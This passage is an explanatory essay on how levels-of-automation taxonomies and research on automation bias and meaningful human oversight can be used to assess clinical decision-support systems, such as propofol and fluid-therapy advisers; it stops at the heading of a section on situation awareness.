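# Levels of automation and situation awareness as tests of decision-support systems

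## Decision-support systems and the person who decides

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision for which a person remains formally responsible. Doctors, judges, air traffic controllers and hiring managers work with such systems, and the usual reassurance is that a person still has the last word. Two ideas from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, can be used to check that reassurance. The taxonomy of types and levels of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 describes how much of a task a machine has taken over. Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness describes what a person has to know about a situation to act well in it.

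An anaesthetist keeps a patient asleep with a continuous infusion of the drug propofol and adjusts the rate during the operation, partly by watching an index of brain activity. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads the same monitors and recommends when to raise or lower the propofol and when to give drugs for blood pressure and heart rate. The system only advises, and the anaesthetist "retains full authority and responsibility for clinical decisions". The system was run on the records of 1,008 patients in six Chinese hospitals, so no anaesthetist saw its advice. When doctor and system both adjusted the propofol, they moved it in the same direction 68.6% of the time. For the other drugs, overall agreement was 26.3%. No independent expert judged the disagreements, so the study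 can't establish whether the doctor or the system was right.

Now suppose that the advice does appear on a screen. The anaesthetist was about to raise the rate, the advice is to lower it, and she lowers it. She may have looked at the monitor again and changed her mind, or she may have been busy with something else and assumed that the software was right. In both cases, the record of the operation would look the same and the hospital would call her the decision-maker. But the decision is hers in more than name only if she was able to recognise a bad suggestion and ready to refuse it.

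### Advice and full automation

In full automation, the machine selects an action and carries it out without waiting for a person to approve it. The same algorithm can also serve as decision support, so the difference often lies in how the software is used. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues (2022) tested a system that other researchers had designed to give intravenous fluid during surgery without human intervention. They had a senior anaesthetist check each dose before the pump delivered it. The anaesthetists accepted 165 of the 205 proposed doses. Of the 40 refusals, 26 were due to bad input, such as an irregular heartbeat, a poor pulse signal or surgery that disturbed the monitor. In the other 14, the anaesthetist read the displayed data and judged the fluid unwarranted. The target was at least 95% acceptance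 in almost every patient, and an expert committee stopped the trial after nineteen patients because acceptance fell below 95% in eight of them.

A commercial product has also moved from automation to advice. It prompts the clinician to consider a dose of fluid. According to the *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019*, its makers built it on algorithms first developed for a fully automatic system. The product is a recommender, which is software that proposes a course of action as well as displaying information.

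In a middle arrangement, the machine announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The older ten-level scale of automation places this one step above a machine that waits for approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the step is a change of kind. A person whose approval the system needs is a gate, because nothing happens without her. A person with a veto is a switch, because the process runs by default and she can only divert it. But being a gate is not enough for oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is not overseeing them, even though every outcome causally depends on her approval.

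### From the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

The question of what to leave to people is older than modern computing. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list, about what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who took the list literally would give each function to whichever performs it better.

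The Fitts list came with a warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and with a note that maintaining skills was a separate consideration. Critics have since objected that the list treats a job as a set of separable tasks, when giving one task to a machine changes the work that remains. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends it as a simple theory that captures the main reason people automate, which is performance. The entries of interest for decision support are judgement and inductive reasoning, which the list assigned to humans and which recommenders are now designed to assist with or perform.

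As machines took over more functions, operators moved from doing the work to supervising it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this as supervisory control: a person sets goals for a computer, the computer controls the process through its own sensors and actuators, and the person monitors it and occasionally intervenes. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) analysed how this arrangement affects the supervisor. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks.

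Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill, and physical skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process no better than an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which demands more skill than running it normally.

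Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. A supervisor who has to step in at once lacks that time and acts on very little information.

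Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

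The last difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's reasoning as it happens, since the computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more variables into account than she does. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

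Not all of this applies to a recommender. An anaesthetist who approves each dose still acts many times an hour, so the points about idle hands and long empty watches apply less. But Bainbridge also argued that if the operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well drive a more reliable device directly, and that someone who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in thinking. She also cites a study by A. R. Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

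Calling supervision an "impossible task" seems too strong as a general claim. In the fluid trial of Gricourt and colleagues, most refusals required the anaesthetist to know that a reading was false, not to out-calculate the algorithm. A supervisor who calculates less well than the machine can still have information that the machine lacks, provided she is paying attention to the patient as well as to the recommendation.

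### Out of the loop, complacency and automation bias

Researchers have since named the ways supervision breaks down. An operator is *out of the loop* when she has lost the awareness or skill needed to step in when automation fails. For example, a pilot whose autopilot disconnects may first have to find out what the aircraft is doing. *Complacency* means checking automation, or the data behind it, less than its reliability warrants, as when an anaesthetist stops looking at the blood-pressure trace because the pump has worked well all morning. *Automation bias* means following wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it (an error of omission). A doctor might give a tenfold overdose because the system recommended it, or overlook a falling blood pressure because no alarm sounded.

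Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings are discouraging for any organisation whose safeguard is a written instruction that staff use their own judgement. They may be too pessimistic about training in general, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), cites evidence that people who meet system errors during training can become better at spotting them later.

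They also point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system is reliable. This makes complacency hard to prove. Someone who checks one recommendation in fifty may be negligent or may be using her time sensibly. An investigator can't tell which from a missed failure alone, and needs a standard for how much checking that system warranted.

### What meaningful oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

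- **Causal power.** She can change the relevant outcome. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a procedure in which nobody acts on her objections.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any of the available courses and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
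- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest outweighs that wish.

Time is not listed as a separate condition because a shortage of it undermines several of the others. An anaesthetist with a few seconds to respond may not learn what she needs to know, and with only a fraction of a second she may not reach the button. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions together for moral responsibility, so a hospital that deprives a doctor of the facts or of the power to refuse cannot consistently hold her responsible for the result.

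Sterz and colleagues keep the conditions vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough. Later work fills in some practical detail. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish several ways the knowledge condition can fail: the relevant cue may be missing from the display, or the overseer may overlook or misread it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a recommendation must not harm the overseer's career, which matters wherever managers count cases per hour. As for intentions, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers cannot keep out people with bad motives, though they can make the job more motivating.

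Not everyone would call the anaesthetist an overseer. Baum and Laux reserve the word for someone outside the decision process who can correct it. On their view, she is part of the process when she approves a dose, and is an overseer only if she also monitors the system from outside and is prepared to intervene. One person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people the system ranks lower. Baum and Laux suggest that somebody else should review the pattern of decisions over time, which seems sensible for hospitals too, although it does not help the patient being operated on at the time.

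### Authority, influence and the feeling of control

Formal authority, actual influence and the feeling of control are easily confused, but a person using a decision-support system can have one without the others. An anaesthetist has formal authority if the protocol assigns the decision to her. She has actual influence if the patient would have received a different dose had she judged differently. She has the feeling of control if she feels that she brought about the outcome.

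*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows that how responsible people feel can correspond only loosely to the facts. The researchers asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions and seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out any others as unsafe. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last round the drone crashed whatever they did, and afterwards they rated their responsibility. People with a single selectable action felt less responsible than the other participants, and also felt that they had known less and caused less. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six actions.

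The machine could remove four of six options without detectably reducing how responsible participants felt. The participants were not drone operators and their decisions had no real consequences, so the result may not transfer to professionals. Still, it suggests that a system could make people feel responsible without giving them real control, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices for that purpose. Participants used the right to reject every option, which seems like a strong safeguard in principle, in fewer than 2% of decisions.

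Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to influence. The anaesthetists in the Chinese hospitals adjusted the propofol in the direction the system advised 68.6% of the time without seeing its advice. If they were then shown the advice and agreed with it 98% of the time, it would clearly have changed what they did, but the acceptance rate could not show whether they had learned from the advice or were following it without thinking.

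The taxonomy of automation mostly describes formal authority. It sets out which parts of the task the machine performs and whether it must wait for a person's approval. This shows the most that her judgement could change, but not whether her approval is meaningful. Situation awareness, which covers perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, concerns the knowledge condition because it affects whether she could tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Neither idea covers her feeling of control or her willingness to refuse. An anaesthetist may understand the patient perfectly and still accept the suggested dose because refusals annoy her department. Testing her actual influence requires giving her a wrong recommendation, preferably in a simulator, and seeing whether the patient gets the wrong dose.

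## Theory: the types and levels of automation

The 1951 report that contained the Fitts list already treated automation as a matter of degree. As de Winter and Dodou point out, it described four arrangements for air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control monitored by a person, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and control by people with the help of good displays and data analysis. But people still commonly thought of a system as either automated or not. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels to counter that view, as Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

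### The ten-level scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the wording of the scale. The table paraphrases this revision, which is the best-known version now. The levels in bold matter most for a recommender, and the invented examples show what each of these would mean for an anaesthetist giving propofol.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
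|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks | |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | |
| **6** | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The pump lowers the rate after 30 seconds unless she presses "cancel" |
| **5** | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The pump lowers the rate once she presses "accept" |
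| **4** | Suggests one option | The screen suggests a lower rate, and she sets the pump herself |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| **2** | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists all the rates she could choose |
| 1 | Offers no help | |

If the anaesthetist is busy and doesn't respond, the rate stays the same at levels 2, 4 and 5 but changes at level 6. This is the step from gate to switch that Baum and Laux describe. Below level 6, her inattention can do harm only by delaying a change the patient needed.

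Levels 4 and 5 give the anaesthetist the same authority but different work. At level 4, she has to set the pump herself whether or not she follows the advice. At level 5, accepting the advice takes one press and anything else takes longer, so she has a reason to accept when she is busy. Level 2 seems to leave the most to her judgement, though how much depends largely on how the software arranges the options. If it lists the option with the best predicted result first, the system comes close to level 4, even though she can still choose any entry.

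The scale also does not specify how long the veto period at level 6 should be. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version mentions only a restricted time. A day may be enough for a manager to stop a rejection letter, but an anaesthetist may need more than thirty seconds to make sense of an unusual heart trace.

The numbers only rank the levels, so it makes no sense to average them or to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how much the computer contributes to the choice, levels 5 and 6 in what the person must do to permit or prevent the action, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person learns about it. For someone who is meant to make the decision, the step from 5 to 6 matters much more than the step from 8 to 9, because at both level 8 and level 9 the machine has already acted.

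The scale also has a gap, since it mostly covers choosing and acting. Two systems that each suggest a single propofol rate are both at level 4, even if only one displays the readings behind its suggestion. But the anaesthetist can notice that a sensor has come loose only if she sees the readings.

### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues filled this gap by dividing a task into four stages, which roughly follow how a person senses information, works out what it means, decides and acts. A machine can do none, some or all of each stage, so a system has a separate level of automation for each stage instead of one overall level. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that the stages are a simplification, because people often carry out several at once.

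Acquiring information means sensing and recording data. A radar that scans the sky in a fixed pattern does this at a low level of automation. A more automated system also organises the data, for instance by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting one that may have a problem. A still more automated system filters the data, so the controller sees only the items the software has selected.

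Highlighting leaves the raw data visible, but filtering does not. A controller can still find the right aircraft on her screen if the software highlights the wrong one, but if it has filtered out the aircraft that is in trouble, she cannot tell this from the screen. The same choice arises in many recommenders. A hiring tool that marks promising applications lets the manager read the others, whereas one that forwards only the promising applications rejects the rest before the manager sees them.

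Analysing information means working out what the data imply. This can involve prediction, as when a cockpit display projects the future path of another aircraft, or combining several pieces of information. For example, where two runways converge, a display can show controllers the relative positions of aircraft approaching each runway, so they do not have to work out the geometry in their heads. The index of brain activity that anaesthetists watch also belongs at this stage, because software computes it from electrical signals.

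Selecting a decision differs from analysis because it depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Forecasting that two aircraft will come too close is analysis, while advising a controller to turn one of them also involves a judgement about how much delay to accept to reduce the risk of a collision. The system's designers have usually made that judgement in advance, and the controller may not know what it was.

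The ten-level scale describes automation at this stage. The paper compares two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. In an airliner, a ground-proximity warning system recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can follow or ignore (level 4). An automatic collision-avoidance system for combat aircraft takes control if the pilot doesn't act (level 7). Both must detect the same danger, so they can be equally automated at the stages of acquiring and analysing information.

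The last stage is carrying out the decision, where the machine replaces a person's hand or voice. Automation of this stage also varies in degree. Some photocopiers only copy, for example, while others also sort, collate and staple. In air traffic control, a controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can do so by pressing a single key.

A system's levels of automation at the four stages make up its profile. Parasuraman and colleagues drew profiles of two imaginary systems, one that automated little besides the acquisition of information and one that heavily automated all four stages. Real recommenders often fall between the two. The propofol adviser tested by Chen and colleagues and the fluid system tested by Gricourt and colleagues both collect and analyse readings from monitors without help. The propofol adviser then suggests a change and leaves the anaesthetist to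 make it (level 4). The fluid system proposes a dose, which the pump delivers as soon as the anaesthetist agrees (level 5). Without the approval step, the fluid system would be at level 7 or above, even though it would gather and analyse data in the same way.

One system is clearly more automated than another if it does at least as much at every stage and more at one of them. Many pairs of profiles can't be ranked this way. For example, a display might filter its data heavily and recommend nothing, while an adviser shows all its data and suggests a dose. Researchers who want a single ranking use the *degree of automation*, in which higher levels and later stages both count as more. The adviser would then usually rank above the display, because selecting a decision comes later than acquiring information. This ranking is a convention, and a hospital might reasonably worry more about the data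 the display filters out.

### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide design as well as describe systems. They presented it as "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and to what extent. The designer first chooses which stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then considers how a person would perform with the resulting system. They called the effects on human performance the primary criteria and discussed four areas of performance.

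Automation is supposed to reduce mental workload, but a system that is awkward to switch on, or that needs a lot of data entry, can increase it when the person is busiest. Automation can also reduce situation awareness. People notice changes less well when someone or something else has made them, and a person who no longer weighs the evidence for each decision may lose track of it. Complacency becomes a danger when the automation is very reliable but not perfect. Finally, someone who never makes a certain kind of decision gradually loses skill at it.

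If research on similar systems shows that people do better with advice at level 4 than with none, and worse above level 6, the designer has a provisional range of 4 to 6. She then applies the secondary criteria, mainly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions. If a wrong action could kill someone, she may settle on level 4. She then repeats the procedure with the revised design, since a change at one stage can affect what the person needs at another.

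Treating reliability separately from human performance is convenient, but the two interact. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. A small calculation shows why this matters for a recommender. If a system makes *n* recommendations, a share *r* of them are right, and the person catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, then the number of wrong recommendations that take effect is

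*n* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations about patient care, 98% of them right, and the person using it catches 90% of the errors. Then 20 recommendations are wrong and 2 of those take effect. If an update raises the accuracy to 99%, but the person relaxes and catches only 70% of the errors, 10 recommendations are wrong and 3 take effect. The update makes patients safer only if she still catches more than 80% of the errors. This invented example leaves out the good advice that she wrongly rejects, but it shows that a designer can't tell from the software's accuracy alone whether a more accurate recommender is safer.

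The procedure sets an upper bound on the level of automation. The primary criteria show the level above which people perform worse, and the secondary criteria may show that the designer should stop at a lower one. Neither gives her a reason to automate up to the limit. As the calculation above suggests, high reliability doesn't show that a person can cope with more automation either. If people perform badly above level 6, making a level 8 machine more reliable still leaves them badly prepared for its failures.

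High levels of decision automation are easier to justify where errors do little harm or where nobody will ever have to take over. They also make sense where a person could not react in time, as in some emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. But Parasuraman and colleagues argue that if a person must be able to take over in abnormal conditions, the designer has to show that the system will not cause loss of awareness, complacency or loss of skill.

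This seems right, because normal operation provides little evidence of whether the operator could handle a failure. If a system fails once a year, it can run well for eleven months even if its operator could no longer cope with a failure. The operator may not discover that she has lost the skill until she needs it, but the designer can stage failures in a simulator before the system goes into use.

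The paper also describes how a designer who automates risky decisions to a high level can reduce the risk by keeping part of their execution manual. Suppose software works out a new route for an aircraft. If the controller can send it to the pilot with one key, she may do so without reading it. Entering the new heading and altitude herself is slower, but she has to look at them, which gives her another chance to notice if the altitude is wrong.

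The kind of manual step matters. A person can press a confirmation button without taking in what she is confirming. Copying numbers is better in this respect, but as Bainbridge warned about log-keeping, people can write down figures without thinking about them. Copying also takes time and introduces typing errors, so a designer would have to test whether it catches more errors than it causes.

Drawing on a 1998 report by a panel of human-factors specialists, Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated the procedure with recommendations for air traffic control. They supported high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the system proved reliable. For decisions, they supported high levels only where the risk was low. Otherwise, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option (level 4). For example, when an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of other aircraft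 nearby, software might suggest a safe path but should not carry it out. If designers did automate risky decisions to a higher level, they should give the controller some part in carrying them out, so that she could review the decision at the last moment.

Level 4 still carries risks. The panel warned, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, that controllers who come to rely on advice about conflicts between aircraft may lose skill in resolving them. A controller who follows every suggestion at level 4 gets little more practice in deciding than one who approves every suggestion at level 5. The recommendation leaves the decision to the controller, but whether she stays able to make it well without advice depends on how she uses that advice.

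### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided the work differently a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their four functions are monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
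|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | P | P | P | P |
| 2. Action support | P + C | P | P | P + C |
| 3. Batch processing | P + C | P | P | C |
| 4. Shared control | P + C | P + C | P | P + C |
| 5. Decision support | P + C | P + C | P | C |
| 6. Blended decision-making | P + C | P + C | P + C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | P + C | C | P | C |
| 8. Automated decision-making | P + C | P + C | C | C |
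| 9. Supervisory control | P + C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

Endsley and Kaber use "decision support" for one level, at which the computer also implements the choice. In the wider sense of the term, several of their levels count as decision support.

This taxonomy is useful for judging a recommender mainly because it separates generating options from selecting one. The person makes the choice in both a decision-support system (level 5) and a rigid system (level 7), but she can add her own options only at level 5. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is falling and the software offers three doses of a drug that raises it. If the patient is bleeding, the right response may be to tell the surgeon, which is not on the list. At level 7, the anaesthetist can only pick one of the three doses, even if none is a good option. On the ten-level scale, the same system would appear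 to leave her a good deal of freedom, because it offers several options and waits for her to choose.

Endsley and Kaber, however, treat acquiring and analysing information as parts of monitoring. The person and the computer share monitoring at nearly all their levels, so the taxonomy doesn't distinguish software that highlights data from software that filters it. Someone who assesses a recommender should find out both whether the user can see data that the software rates as unimportant and whether the user can choose an action that the software did not propose.

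The table also shows how hard it is to rank systems in a single order. At level 6 the person and the computer share the selection of an option, but at level 7 the person alone selects. Level 7 ranks higher only because the computer has taken over generating the options. Whether that is more automation depends on which function one cares about.

### Objections to dividing the work

Some critics reject assigning functions to people and machines at all. A familiar objection to the Fitts list is that automating one task changes the work that remains. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, extend this objection to every method that treats machines as simple substitutes for people. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list and its descendants.) According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods also reject the idea that people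 and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In their view, using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than cancelling a human weakness.

A hospital might buy a propofol adviser to save anaesthetists some calculation. Managers might then give each anaesthetist more patients. Trainees might learn how the drug works from the adviser instead of from their own mistakes, and experienced staff might start to assume that all is well when the adviser makes no suggestion. A profile of the adviser's automation at each of the four stages would not show these changes. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines can get along, rather than who does what.

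In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who created the four-stage model, objected that their critics had caricatured it as "abracadabra" and had made factual and conceptual errors in describing it. They have a strong defence against the charge that they believed in simple substitution. The abstract of their 2000 paper already stated that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new demands for coordination, and all four areas of the primary criteria concern such changes.

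The design procedure works only if the designer can foresee the changes that her chosen stage and level of automation will cause. Dekker and Woods doubt that she can, because people adapt in ways that depend on their workplace. The criteria would help her anticipate that trainees may lose practice, but not that managers will increase the caseload.

Defenders of allocation also argue that it is needed in practice. De Winter and Dodou report Gavan Lintern's argument that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in who does what, and Sheridan's complaint that cooperation between people and machines still lacked a useful definition. They add that theories of cooperation are hard to refute and don't give explicit answers about whether to automate a function. They are right that somebody has to make these choices, such as whether a pump waits for approval, but this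 does not show that a scale of levels helps people make them well.

### Systems that do not form a ladder

Some of the strongest evidence against rigid levels comes from airlines. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in 2013 that several airlines had at first defined levels of automation as a hierarchy in their policies. After some experience with training and operations, several concluded that the definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". An airliner has an autopilot that flies it, a flight director that shows the pilot what to fly, an automatic throttle, and a computer that manages the route. Pilots can switch these on separately or in many combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

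Jamieson and Skraaning quote this report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) and add cases from other industries. In process plants, controllers, protective devices and automatic procedures work together, and assigning a configuration to a level is largely guesswork. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect said a technical group had spent five or six meetings on the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody did. The architect told Jamieson that the idea was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

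The obvious reply is to use several scales, one for each stage or each device. The four-stage model already does this, and an airline could describe the autopilot and the throttle separately. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the more scales a designer needs, the closer she comes to describing each system individually, and the less she can learn from other systems with the same levels. The airlines' experience is therefore a strong objection to a single scale, but a weaker one to a profile that gives a level for each stage. A four-stage profile is manageable for a recommender that makes one kind of suggestion to one person, but an operating theatre with a dozen alarms, dose calculators and advisory systems would face the airlines' problem.

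In 2000, Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than he expected, a comment that Shneiderman (2020) quotes with approval in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Sheridan also wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide design. The criticism that the levels fail as a design tool therefore applies to the 2000 model, which explicitly offered design guidance, but not to the original scale.

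### Whether levels predict how people perform

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the failure of levels to predict how people perform a bigger problem than the untidiness of real systems. They have studied complex process control in realistic simulators for twenty years and found human-factors models of little use for predicting performance. Laboratory experiments show some regular effects of stage and level. But 14 of the 18 studies in the main statistical summary of that research used students as participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt its conclusions carry over to expert work.

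Jamieson and Skraaning cite H. E. Price, who warned in 1985 that methods of allocating functions would need large quantities of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. Price thought such data would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning believe he has turned out to be right, and suggest that the concepts themselves may be at fault. They take this idea from Nehemiah Jordan, who argued in 1963 that when diligent work leads a science into a dead end, the likely cause is bad concepts rather than a lack of facts.

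They were responding to David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, who had reviewed the approach's problems in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results, and proposed describing each level in more detail. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) said that these descriptions should state how each allocation of functions affects performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He defended the existing levels as handy and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers.

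Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They remark that the idea of levels is still in its infancy after 65 years. They also see no reason to think more detail would make the model's predictions more accurate.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Christopher Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the model in places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was less optimistic. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote in the same exchange that a science of allocating functions "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. This is a considerable retreat from the "objective basis" that he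 and his co-authors had offered in 2000.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument against designers who want to use levels in place of testing. Nobody should approve a recommender for operating theatres on the ground that level 4 is generally safe. But levels can help people decide what to test. If a system filters its data, the test should include a case in which the filter hides the crucial reading. If it suggests one option, the test should include a bad suggestion. If it restricts the person to a list, the test should include a case in which the right answer is missing. Even Missy Cummings, who according to Kaber saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, did not rule out this use.

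### Control and interdependence

Ben Shneiderman objects that the ten-level scale puts human control at one end and automation at the other, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He admits that one of his textbooks taught this. He now proposes a separate axis for each. Elevators and digital cameras are highly automated, yet people feel that they operate them. A surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control than she would have with her hands alone.

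In Shneiderman's scheme, each combination of human control and automation has its uses. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano has high human control and low automation because the point is to do it oneself. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

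He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control, either of which can be deadly. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, and its designers were so sure of it that the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Jet aircraft also limit human control, with a safety lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground.

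Shneiderman's objection is stronger against the ten-level scale than against the four stages. A system can automate almost all data acquisition and analysis and leave the choice entirely to the person, which combines high automation with high human control. Shneiderman acknowledges the stages but maintains that the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which recommended that systems do no more than make a suggestion for risky decisions in air traffic control.

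His own second axis also needs more definition before it can help judge a recommender. It isn't clear where an anaesthetist belongs on it if she has to approve every dose but can't tell good doses from bad ones.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object that levels of automation describe how work is divided but leave out how the parties depend on each other. In their method, *coactive design*, the designer lists what each step of a task requires and notes whether the person and the machine can each meet each requirement alone, can meet it but may fail, can only contribute, or can't help at all. She then works out how each could support the other, and from this what they need to be able to observe, predict and direct in each other's behaviour. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), criticises powerful but uncommunicative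 automation whose actions people can neither predict nor direct.

The fluid trial of Gricourt and colleagues fits this approach well. On the ten-level scale, the most important fact about the system is that it waited for approval. But most of the anaesthetists' refusals involved bad input, such as a poor pulse signal. An analysis of interdependence would show that the software can misread the patient when surgery disturbs the monitor, and that the anaesthetist can often see this happening. The screen would therefore have to show her the signal next to the dose, and she would need a quick way to make the software wait. A designer could put the system at level 5 without noticing either requirement.

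Such an analysis requires much more information than a scale does. Kaber notes that it needs data on what each party can do and a planned workflow, which designers rarely have at the start of a project. He therefore assigns the methods to different phases. Designers use levels at the concept stage to identify feasible divisions of work and make a first projection of their results. Engineers use coactive design when they work out the details and study prototypes. Observation of the system in use can then show how people adapt to it, which most concerned Dekker and Woods.

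Endsley reached a similar compromise in the exchange. According to Kaber's summary, she considers levels useful but thinks designers need a model that covers more factors. In her model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level of automation is one of several design choices. Her slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* show a range from manual control, through help with implementation and help with decisions, to supervisory control and full automation. They also cover which functions to automate and when. The model relates these choices and the interface design to the operator's attention, engagement and trust, and so to whether the operator understands the situation well enough to step in.

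## Theory: Endsley's model of situation awareness

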